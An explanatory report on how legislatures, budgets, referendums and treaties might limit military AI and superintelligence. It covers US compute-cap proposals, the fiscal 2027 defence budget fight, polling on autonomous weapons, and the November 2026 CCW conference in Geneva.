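The best-known call for a halt came from the Future of Life Institute, an American group concerned with extreme risks. Its October 2025 statement asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement doesn't define a threshold, so lawmakers would have to set one that officials could measure. The next month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty that would forbid training above 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the compute used to train today's leading models.

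The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, is closer to a licence. It would require developers to put models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP through an Energy Department testing programme before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The department would also study ways to manage superintelligence, including nationalisation. Since the bill mainly controls release, a company could still train a larger model and keep it in-house.

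In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centres. It would slow growth in the computing power available to everyone, including the companies that supply the Pentagon, but developers could still train more capable models in their existing data centres.

Some companies support compulsory rules. OpenAI backs federal testing of advanced models and says it wants legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI. But the accord that President Trump signed with Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies on September 29, 2026, is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, but a company that ignored it would break no law.

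### Whether a civilian cap would move the work into secret

If Congress forbade companies to train any model above 10²⁶ FLOP but exempted national defence, only the government and its contractors could legally do the most advanced work. Researchers who wanted to continue it would need security clearances and could no longer publish their results or show them to outside examiners. Only the armed forces would have the most powerful models, and the public would know less about such models than it does now.

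Nuclear history supports this fear. While the 1946 Act kept private companies out, the American stockpile grew from about nine warheads to more than a thousand in seven years. The government can also hide how it spends large sums. Congress provided about $106 billion for intelligence in fiscal year 2024 and published little more than the totals.

Cost is the best reason to doubt that secret programmes would fully replace civilian ones. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres because they expect civilian customers to pay for them. Under a cap, taxpayers would cover the whole cost of a larger model, and Congress would have to approve even a secret budget. The Pentagon would also lose the civilian research it now buys cheaply. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens who would struggle to get a security clearance, and others would refuse the work.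 A secret programme would therefore probably advance more slowly than the industry does today, though it could still get well ahead of capped civilian models.

The exemption causes most of the problem, and lawmakers could leave it out. They could apply the same cap to everyone who trains a model, including federal agencies and their contractors. Congress's power over military equipment allows this. To allow for emergencies, lawmakers could require a new statute for each defence model above the limit. Members of Congress would then have to vote publicly to approve the larger model, even if its design stayed secret.

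## Voters, legislatures and the size of defence budgets

Armed forces need new money every year, and in a democracy it comes from taxes or from borrowing that taxpayers must repay. If voters dislike large defence budgets, they might restrain military AI even without a law about AI.

### Kant's argument and the objections to it

Immanuel Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a state whose citizens must consent to war will be slow to start one, because the citizens would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. He thought a king could declare war without giving up any of his own comforts.

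Kant was writing about decisions to go to war. His argument extends to budgets only if citizens are as careful about buying weapons as about using them. That is plausible when a bigger army means higher taxes and more conscripts. Experiments support the part about conscription. *Drafting Support for War* (Horowitz and Levendusky, 2011) reported that Americans were less willing to support a war that would involve a draft.

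Autonomous weapons reduce the need for soldiers, and the political scientist Jonathan Caverley thinks voters will pay generously for machines that do this. In *Democratic Militarism* (2014) he argues that the typical voter pays less than an equal share of the cost of military equipment. Suppose the average income in a country is $100,000, but the median voter earns $60,000. If a flat income tax pays for a drone programme that costs $100 per taxpayer on average, she pays $60. Under a progressive tax she pays even less. Conscription would take a year of her son's life whatever she earned, so she has good reason to prefer the drones.

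Caverley supports this with opinion surveys and with cases that include Victorian Britain, the American war in Vietnam and Israel. His theory suggests that democracies will want more military AI than Kant's argument predicts, and will be more willing to use it. But the discount disappears if the government pays for weapons by cutting services that the middle voter uses. President Trump's 2027 budget proposed roughly this, and he said that week, "We're fighting wars. We can't take care of day care." The budget would raise defence spending to $1.5 trillion and cut other programmes by 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump budget seeks $1.5 trillion in defense spending* (2026).

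Sarah Kreps makes a different objection in *Taxing Wars* (2018). American governments used to raise taxes for their wars, including a 10% income tax surcharge during Vietnam, but they paid for Iraq and Afghanistan mostly by borrowing. Voters who aren't taxed for a war have less reason to ask whether it is worth the cost. In experiments in the United States and Britain, Flores-Macías and Kreps (2017) found that people supported a war less when it would be funded by taxes rather than borrowing. Kant had also seen this problem and wanted states to stop borrowing for wars.

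Germany made such borrowing easier in March 2025, when the outgoing Bundestag voted 513 to 207 to exempt defence spending above 1% of GDP from the constitution's limit on new debt. A new Bundestag had been elected the month before but had not yet met.

Military AI can also be too cheap for voters to notice. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, less than 0.02% of a $1.07 trillion budget. Cancelling it would have saved each taxpayer almost nothing.

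### How opinion responds to spending

Voters do react to the size of the defence budget. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien compared American budgets with answers to the General Social Survey, which interviewed about 1,500 people in most years. It asks whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount on "the military, armaments and defense". Wlezien's model is a subtraction:

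support for more spending = the level people want − the level they think they have

As spending rises towards the level people want, fewer of them ask for more, much as a thermostat turns off the heating once a room is warm. Wlezien found this pattern for defence. In January 1981, for example, about half of Americans told Gallup that the country spent too little on defence. By late 1982, after President Reagan had begun a large military build-up, fewer than one in five said so.

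Politicians respond to voters in turn. Hartley and Russett (1992) studied American military spending from 1965 to 1990 and found that changes in public opinion helped predict changes in the budget. The effect was modest, and Soviet military spending also affected the budget.

This is fairly good evidence that voters limit total defence spending, but much weaker evidence that they limit military AI, because the survey question covers soldiers' pay, submarines and software together. People can also want more spending when they feel threatened, so a rival's drone swarm could increase support for a larger budget just when a cap on AI would matter most.

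### What people say about autonomous weapons

Polls that ask directly about autonomous weapons usually find more opponents than supporters. In 2013 Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about the trend towards "completely autonomous" weapons in war, and 55% were opposed while 26% were in favour. In 2020 Ipsos put a longer question to about 19,000 people in 28 countries, explaining that the weapons, unlike current drones, select and attack targets without human intervention. About six in ten opposed using them.

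Michael Horowitz objected that such polls ask about the weapons in isolation. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), he ran two experiments that gave Americans different information before asking for their views. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more supportive of using the weapons if this would protect American troops, as Caverley's theory would predict.

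Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2024) also found that Americans' opposition depended heavily on whether they thought the machine would make more mistakes than a human operator. If that is right, opposition should weaken as the software improves.

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults, 48% said the government should never use AI to determine the target of a military strike, 24% said it should be allowed to, and the rest were unsure. The question is broader than Carpenter's because it could also cover a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve. Some respondents may therefore have rejected something the Pentagon already does.

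Pollsters rarely ask about a limit on AI capability. The Future of Life Institute came close in a survey of 2,000 American adults, published in October 2025, in which 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or should never build it. The institute campaigns for such a halt, and its question was not about armies or what China might do. Horowitz's results suggest that support would fall if the question covered those subjects.

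### Swiss votes on fighter jets

Swiss voters sometimes decide on a weapon directly. In 1993 opponents of a plan to buy 34 American F/A-18 fighters forced a vote on banning new warplanes, and 57% voted against the ban. In 2014 the government wanted to buy 22 Swedish Gripen jets for about 3.1 billion francs. Swiss citizens can't normally call a referendum on an arms purchase, but this one needed a law to set up its fund, so opponents could call a referendum on the law. The purchase was stopped when 53% voted against the law.

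In 2020 the Swiss government asked voters to approve up to 6 billion francs for new fighters without saying which model it would buy. They agreed by fewer than 9,000 votes out of more than 3 million. The following year the government chose the American F-35, probably the most software-dependent fighter on offer. Opponents collected signatures for an initiative to stop the purchase, but the government signed the contract in September 2022, before the initiative could go to a vote.

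The Americans later raised the price. In December 2025 the Swiss government said it would stay within the voters' limit of 6 billion francs and buy as many jets as that would cover, fewer than the planned 36. The limit held, at least at that point, but it reduced the number of aircraft without affecting what each one could do.

These votes show that citizens can stop a weapon when the ballot question names it. A referendum on military AI would be harder to write. "Should the army buy 5,000 armed drones?" is a clear question, but the army could update the drones' software many times after the vote.

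### The American budget for 2027

The Trump administration's request for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, would raise Pentagon funding by 44%. The ordinary part of the request needs some Democratic votes in the Senate. The other $350 billion depends on reconciliation, a process that doesn't require Democratic votes. Congress first used reconciliation for defence spending in 2025, according to Defense One (2026).

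The budget documents use several totals that are easy to confuse.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | Everything the administration asked for in national defence |
| $1.14 trillion | The ordinary part, which both authorization bills would approve |
| $1.07 trillion | The main Pentagon spending bill, which leaves out military construction and nuclear weapons |
| $350 billion | The part that depends on reconciliation |
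| $60 billion | The most that the House's budget plan would let its defence committee add through reconciliation |

Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting chief financial officer, said the department wanted reconciliation money for one-time increases and for more freedom over when to spend it, according to the Congressional Research Service. That freedom takes some control away from Congress. The armed services committees, rather than the appropriators, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill. The 2025 law gave money for broad purposes, and no accompanying report linked each sum to a budget line. A legislator who wanted to refuse money for one kind of targeting software would have trouble finding it in such a bill.

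Members of both parties objected. Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Coons asking the administration to "explain to me how you're spending the first $150 billion". Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, wanted most or all of the money in the regular budget.

The House acted on both parts on July 22. It passed the authorization act by 216 votes to 212, according to roll call 278 in the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 22, 2026* (2026). Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA* has the same figures, so MeriTalk's count of 219 to 206 appears to be wrong. Six Democrats voted for the bill and seven Republicans voted against it.

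The House also passed its budget plan that day, by 216 to 214. A reconciliation bill can't begin until both chambers adopt the same plan, and the Senate had not adopted one by mid-November. The House meant the $60 billion for urgent needs connected with the war in Iran, according to Legal 500. Republicans planned to deal with the rest of the $350 billion in a later bill.

Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the authorization act eight days earlier. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions against Iran and the bill's total cost, MeriTalk reported. The bill's AI rules, many of which Democrats had written, stalled with the rest of it.

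### What would be left without reconciliation

Drones are the largest identifiable AI-related item at risk. The Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced an earlier drone initiative, Replicator. The group had $225.9 million the year before, so its budget would grow more than 240-fold. NDTV Profit's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback* reports that the Pentagon gave little justification for the increase.

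Washington Technology's *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon's FY27 spending plans* (2026) lists the whole $54.6 billion among the losses if reconciliation fails, which slightly overstates the cut. The reconciliation request contains $53.6 billion for drones, leaving about $1 billion in the ordinary budget, and the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* gives the group $1 billion. If reconciliation fails, the group would lose about 98% of what the Pentagon requested but still have more than four times its previous budget.

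The total for AI is harder to work out. The Pentagon's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) puts $102.5 billion of the reconciliation request under "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The drone money makes up roughly half of that. The Congressional Research Service says the request also includes AI, but the heading is broad enough to cover technology that has little to do with it. Much of the drone money would buy airframes, motors and warheads, and some would pay for systems to shoot down enemy drones. Other headings also fund some autonomous systems, such as advanced munitions. A fair estimate is that Congress would withhold at least $54 billion from programmes that rely on AI, but much less from AI itself.

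Some of the money could return through the ordinary budget. In mid-November Senate Republicans produced a draft spending bill of $1.0727 trillion, within about $25 million of the request for the same accounts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says the draft puts almost $92 billion more than requested into priority areas, including drones and defences against them. Since the total is almost the same as the request, other areas would have to receive less than requested.

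Other AI programmes never depended on reconciliation. The Pentagon asked for about $2.6 billion in ordinary funds for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. The Congressional Research Service lists figures from three committees, all of which would approve at least $2.4 billion. If reconciliation failed, the purchase of small drones would therefore slow far more than the development of these jets.

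The Senate committee says the total in its draft would be the largest annual discretionary investment in defence in American history, after adjusting for inflation.

Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that by early December the reconciliation plan appeared to have reached a dead end. Senate Republicans had called for a bill before the new Congress meets on January 3, but they disagreed about its size, and members who had lost their seats might not turn up to vote. Another stopgap law after December 11 would keep ordinary programmes funded but add no money for those that rely on reconciliation.

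### What voters were judging

According to Greenberg Traurig, Democrats won both chambers on November 3, with at least 255 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats, counting allied independents. IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they are considering a defence budget closer to $1 trillion. Adam Smith, who is likely to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants an approach that requires neither more than $1 trillion nor "draconian cuts to critical domestic programmes".

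This seems to fit Kant's argument somewhat, since an unpopular war and a large bill helped produce a majority that wants to spend less. Smith's complaint about domestic cuts also shows that voters can notice the cost of weapons without a new tax, even though the government was already borrowing nearly $2 trillion a year.

But there is little sign that voters were judging military AI. Six months before the election, NDTV Profit described them as mainly worried about the cost of living. AI did feature in the campaign. A political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million, chiefly to support candidates who favour light rules on civilian AI, which is a separate issue from limits on military AI.

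Press reports described the Golden Dome missile shield and a new class of battleship as the programmes most at risk after the election. Both are conspicuous and expensive. Hegseth argued that the Pentagon should get more money because autonomous technology was transforming warfare. Democrats could accept that point and still cut the total, for example by cancelling the battleships and keeping the drones.

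### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned command for drones and robots shows how far an armed force can reorganise itself around AI while its budget is in doubt. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, Hegseth said when he announced it on September 30 that "cheap compute, superintelligence, and advanced commercial manufacturing" had spread low-cost precision weapons. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that a preparatory effort, Project Agincourt, will design the command over the following year.

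A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems runs the project. It already recommends how to divide money among the armed services and is testing a faster way to buy drones, in which operators and manufacturers work together. National Law Review reports that the services still do most of the buying. The day after Hegseth's speech, the acting Army secretary ordered the army to set up its own command for autonomous systems and to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and other equipment by fiscal year 2028. Congress could refuse the drone group its $54.6 billion without stopping the army's plans, because the army has its own budget.

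The Senate has one useful check, since it would have to confirm the command's four-star leader. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* says the Pentagon plans to name a candidate for the President to nominate by early January, when Democrats take over the Senate. They could delay the confirmation until the Pentagon promised to keep a person in control of attacks. That promise would be political, and a later commander might not feel bound by it.

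### Ceilings and targets outside the United States

Japan once had the kind of limit that might appeal to opponents of military AI. In 1976 Prime Minister Takeo Miki's cabinet decided to keep defence spending within 1% of gross national product. No statute required this, and Yasuhiro Nakasone's government dropped the limit a decade later. The 1987 defence budget came to 1.004%.

The ceiling rose with the economy. Japan's defence budget grew from about 1.5 trillion yen in 1976 to 3.5 trillion in 1987, though inflation accounts for part of that. Over the same years Japan began to fly the F-15, then one of the most advanced fighters. The habit of spending about 1% lasted much longer than the formal rule. In 2022 the government set a target of 2% by fiscal year 2027, and Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government later brought it forward by two years.

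NATO's spending target makes it harder for parliaments to hold defence budgets down. In June 2025 its members agreed to spend 5% of GDP a year by 2035, with at least 3.5% for core military needs and up to 1.5% for related items such as infrastructure, cyber defence and innovation. National parliaments can still reject a budget, but a minister can now describe that as breaking a promise to allies. The US Senate Appropriations Committee used the target in this way when it pointed out that its own draft came to only 3.22% of American GDP. A government that has trouble finding enough to buy may also welcome expensive AI programmes.

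Parliaments can also lose their vote on defence spending. In May 2025 the EU's governments created SAFE, which offers up to €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, including drones and military AI. The governments used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets them act in serious economic difficulties without the European Parliament's approval. The Parliament's legal affairs committee unanimously rejected that legal basis, and in August the Parliament challenged its use in the EU's Court of Justice.

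The Parliament broadly supported the loans. It asked the court to leave SAFE's effects in place even if the court annulled the regulation, so winning the case would not reduce the lending. A win would still matter for later funds, because a Parliament with a vote could demand conditions, such as extending to the loans the European Defence Fund's ban on weapons that attack people without meaningful human control.

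### Why a spending ceiling is a blunt limit

A budget ceiling leaves the defence ministry to decide what to cut, and AI is seldom the obvious choice. Suppose the targeting software for a drone swarm costs $40 million to develop and each drone costs $20,000. The software and 5,000 drones would cost $140 million. If parliament halves the budget to $70 million, the army can still pay for all the software and buy 1,500 drones, which is 70% fewer, but each is as capable as before. If parliament later restores the money, the army can copy the software onto new drones at almost no cost.

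A budget ceiling does limit capabilities that depend on numbers. If it takes 3,000 drones to overwhelm a city's air defences, an army that can afford only 1,500 can't do it. A ceiling would also limit an army that had to train its own large models, because it would have to pay for the data centres. Most armies can avoid that expense by buying models that companies have already trained for civilian customers, and the cost of matching a given level of performance keeps falling. A budget frozen at today's level could therefore buy better AI every year.

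Tight budgets may even make armies more autonomous. The Straits Times report, from Reuters, describes a growing belief in the Pentagon that it can't keep relying on some of the world's most expensive weapons, and a shift towards cheaper autonomous ones. Soldiers are expensive too, so a ministry that has to save money might replace five drone operators with one operator and better software, and cite the spending ceiling as the reason.

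A defence ministry facing a lower budget ceiling might cut testing, because testing adds no weapons to the force. The Pentagon's independent test office had already lost about half its staff while the administration was asking for a record budget. A parliament that wants a lower ceiling to make military AI safer would need to protect funding for testing separately.

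## Whether one state can hold back alone, and what treaties add

The most common objection to a national cap on military AI is that rivals won't adopt it. If the United States stopped building drones that pick their own targets and Russia kept building them, American soldiers would face a weapon they didn't have. The strength of this objection depends on how much the forbidden capability helps in a war, what it costs the state that builds it, and how soon other states would notice someone building it.

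### A choice between two states

Two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build a class of autonomous drone or hold back. If only one state has the drones, it gains 4 points of security and its rival loses 4. If both have them, the gains and losses cancel out. Building the drones lowers a state's score by 1 point, to account for money and accidents. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. In each cell, A's result comes first.

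| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −4 by holding back. A therefore does better by building in either case, and the same is true of B. So both build and get −1, although each would have got 0 if both had held back.

In February 2026, Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, used the game theory term "prisoner's dilemma" to describe governments that want responsible limits on military AI but don't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

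With other numbers, A should hold back. The next table shows A's results only. If both states hold back, A always gets 0.

| | Only A builds | Only B builds | Both build | A does better by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 3 | −4 | −1 | Building |
| Accidents raise the cost of building to 5 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Holding back |
| The drones give an advantage of only 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Holding back |

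When accidents do serious harm or the drones add little, A should hold back even if B builds them, so A doesn't need a treaty. Accidents with automated weapons sometimes harm the side that owns them. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen.

But the risk of accidents won't stop a state that expects others to suffer much of the damage, as they would if a misread radar signal started a war. Suppose each builder's accidents do 6 points of damage, split equally between the two states, and the advantage is 4 again. A state that builds alone gets 4 − 3 = 1, which is better than the 0 it gets if neither builds. If both build, each gets −6. Neither state has a reason to stop alone, but both would gain a great deal from an agreement to stop.

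An agreement is easier to keep if cheating is likely to be seen. Suppose A and B agree to hold back, and each will start building if it catches the other. If A cheats and B doesn't notice, A gets 3. If B notices in time to build its own drones, A gets −1. With a chance *p* that B notices:

A's expected result from cheating = 3 × (1 − p) − 1 × p = 3 − 4p

A gains from cheating only if *p* is below 75%. At a 50% chance of discovery, A gains 1 point on average, and at 90% it loses 0.6. If the drones gave an advantage of 2 instead of 4, any chance of discovery above 50% would deter A. The calculation assumes that B can catch up quickly. That may be realistic if B only has to load software onto drones it already owns, but not if it first has to build factories.

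### Replies to the arms-race objection

Governments don't know the real numbers. The objection to holding back alone seems strongest for the kind of drone both sides now use in Ukraine. A side that refused to let its drones finish an attack on their own when jammed could lose ground within weeks. The objection is much weaker for capabilities that add little to what an army already has.

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty banning them opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its programme, which Russia's president admitted only in 1992. This history shows that a rival can cheat on a treaty for two decades, but the United States probably lost little by holding back, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and its commanders doubted that germs were much use in battle.

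A legislature can also write a limit that lapses if a rival crosses it. The naval treaty that Britain, France and the United States signed in 1936 limited the guns of new battleships to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if Japan or Italy had not agreed to the limit by April 1937. Japan refused, and the United States switched its next battleships to 16-inch guns. Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns and kept them, because a change would have delayed ships it needed urgently. A state that relies on a lapsing limit therefore has to be able to adapt its weapons quickly once the limit lapses. For military AI, a parliament could allow research and testing on the forbidden software but keep it off weapons in service. That would shorten the delay in deploying the software if the limit lapsed, but it would also make it easier for the state to cheat.

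The condition needs careful wording. A limit that lapses on the President's certification is weak, as Reagan's anti-satellite test showed. If it lapses only when Congress votes, a rival might gain several months. Congress could require intelligence agencies to present their evidence to its committees, with the limit suspended automatically if Congress doesn't vote within 30 days. It could also restrict the suspension to the rival concerned. Many states that joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of poison gas, similarly reserved the right to use gas against an enemy that used it first, while the ban still applied against everyone else.

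Commanders may also support some limits. An officer has little use for a drone that might attack her own troops, or for a planning program whose mistakes nobody can explain. Banning such systems does an army little harm, even if a rival fields them. But commanders' distrust should fade as the software improves, so the limit would lose their support just as it began to matter. An authoritarian ruler may also want such systems sooner, because he fears a coup by his own officers, which a machine won't join.

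The two-state table doesn't fit a small country in an alliance well. Belgium's early bans on mines and cluster munitions hardly changed the balance between NATO and Russia, and its allies kept their own weapons. The United States can't rely on allies in the same way. However, American restraint might affect what rivals build, especially if they copy or steal American software. If a rival stole a targeting program, it would gain the capability too, and the 4-point American advantage would disappear.

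### How a treaty binds a democracy

A treaty can change the choice in the first table by making each state's restraint conditional on the other's. It defines what counts as a violation, and a government that breaks it may lose allies or trade. A treaty has to pass through several stages before it binds a democracy.

Ministers and diplomats negotiate treaties, so legislators usually vote only after their government has settled the wording. Signing a treaty doesn't normally commit the state to all its rules, but the government must not undermine the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify.

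A signed treaty then goes to the legislature. Germany's Bundestag has to pass a statute approving any treaty that governs political relations or requires legislation. In Britain, ministers lay the treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by repeatedly voting against it. The American requirement is harder to meet, because two-thirds of the senators present must vote for the treaty. In 1996 President Clinton signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but only 48 senators voted for it in 1999.

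A ratified treaty may have little effect in a country's own courts. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the country internationally but cannot be enforced in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them. Britain's Landmines Act 1998 made it a crime to use or possess anti-personnel mines, punishable by up to 14 years in prison. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably need a similar law if soldiers and officials were to face penalties for breaking it.

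A government can also attach a reservation to a treaty, which excludes or changes part of the treaty for that state. Some treaties, including the mine treaty, forbid reservations. The United States accepted the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons in 2009 but reserved the right to use these weapons near civilians when it judged that they would cause less harm than the alternatives. It could do the same with a ban on unsupervised drones, since the Pentagon might argue that a drone makes fewer mistakes than a tired operator.

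Most arms treaties let a state leave. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) requires a year's notice, and a state that is at war when the year ends must keep following the rules until the fighting stops. American Presidents have claimed the power to leave treaties without a vote in Congress. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring the government to warn it 120 days before giving notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and its lawyers called the requirement unconstitutional.

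A legislature that wants a treaty limit to last should also write it into a statute that doesn't depend on the treaty. A President who withdrew from the treaty would still need Congress to repeal the statute.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. The convention has separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, and each binds only the states that accept it. But the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so Russia can block a new one even though it would be free not to join.

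Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that Russia, the United States and others resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons at a review conference in 2021. Russia did not want to commit itself in advance. The United States preferred a non-binding text, which it said would clarify what international law already requires and promote responsible conduct.

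In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Netherlands chaired the group and kept revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and a year later more than 70 supported using it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, their chair said in a United Nations transcript.

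The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without intervention. This would probably include a program at headquarters that sends drones to targets it has chosen, since the program and the drones work as one system. The draft warns that nothing is final until the group agrees on everything. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog, questions whether the later consensus on a definition reflects real agreement.

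Campaigners wanted the November conference to begin formal negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

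About 100 countries backed legally binding rules on a short timetable, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Russia also objected to the rules of procedure, which forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings. On the last night, delegates argued over a handful of words until after 4 a.m. on November 21.

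The conference gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) quoted the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, as saying that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The experts can also recommend the instrument's legal form, and a binding protocol is one option, according to A News.

This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to draft an instrument instead of elements for one. But the states have not promised to make it binding, and a single state can block it again in 2028. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

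Thöni told AFP that the process should establish which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which lawful ones states could regulate. Such an instrument could ban drones that hunt people without supervision, but it would be unlikely to restrict the computing power used to train AI, or how well a program can plan a campaign for a general to approve.

Ukraine was among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which cites the Guardian. This is only weak evidence that a country under attack won't reject every limit, because Ukraine could take this position without giving up any drones and probably expected Russia to block the mandate.

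### Votes, summits and talks between rivals

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so Russia and the United States can't veto its resolutions. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. A News reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross counted 163 states supporting that call. In December 2025 the full Assembly had voted 164 to six in favour of a similar text, with the United States and Russia among the six against.

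Assembly resolutions like these don't oblige states to disarm, and "instrument" can mean a political declaration as well as a treaty. Both facts make it easier to vote yes, which may help explain why 163 states supported the resolution while only about 100 backed binding rules in Geneva, though the CCW also has fewer members than the Assembly.

Governments have also held summits on responsible military AI, which produce voluntary commitments. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessments and testing. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine were among them, but the United States and China were not. The United States had endorsed the documents from the first two summits, in 2023 and 2024. Because governments can drop these commitments from one summit to the next, the commitments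 give rivals little reason to hold back.

The United States and China have found it easier to agree on the role of AI in nuclear weapons. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries would suffer terribly from an accidental launch, and neither gains much by letting a machine order a launch.

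Their statement was not a treaty, and it covers only the decision to launch. It would still allow software to detect an incoming attack, estimate that missiles will land in eight minutes and recommend a response. A president who has to decide that quickly may simply follow the recommendation. The two governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that no launch order may rest on an AI warning alone, but each would have to trust the other to comply inside its most secret command centres.

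### A treaty without the major powers

States that want stronger rules can negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines. In 1996 the CCW parties agreed only to tighten restrictions on mines, and that October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban. A two-thirds majority of negotiators could outvote objectors. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea, failed to get it and stayed out. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty.

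The treaty banning anti-personnel mines affected even some countries that never joined it. Legal trade in the mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used them for decades. But Russia has laid them extensively in Ukraine, and in 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine.

States can also get around a consensus requirement by taking a treaty to the UN General Assembly. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required every state's agreement. Supporters took the same text to the Assembly a few days later, and it passed by 154 votes to 3.

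Stop Killer Robots called the CCW a dead end in 2021, Stern reported, and suggested that willing states agree first and then pressure the others. After the 2026 conference, some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider a process outside the CCW.

Such a treaty could have clear rules and start soon. It would give parliaments a common text to write into national law, and a manufacturer in a member state would have to drop forbidden features or lose its home customers. It could also make joint operations awkward for non-members if, for example, a German commander couldn't use targets chosen by an American system.

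However, dozens of poor countries had laid mines, which were cheap, on their own soil, so a treaty could save many lives even without Russia or the United States. The most advanced military AI comes from a few countries, and several of them would stay out of a treaty. For a democracy facing one of those that stayed out, joining would be close to holding back alone. An independent treaty seems most useful for functions that members can do without, such as facial-recognition targeting. Russia's neighbours would find a broad ban on autonomous drones much harder to accept.

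### How five parliaments left the mine treaty

In 2025 five of those neighbours decided to leave the mine treaty. Their governments argued that Russia had never joined it, was using mines freely in Ukraine and might attack them next. They wanted to be able to mine their borders to slow an invasion.

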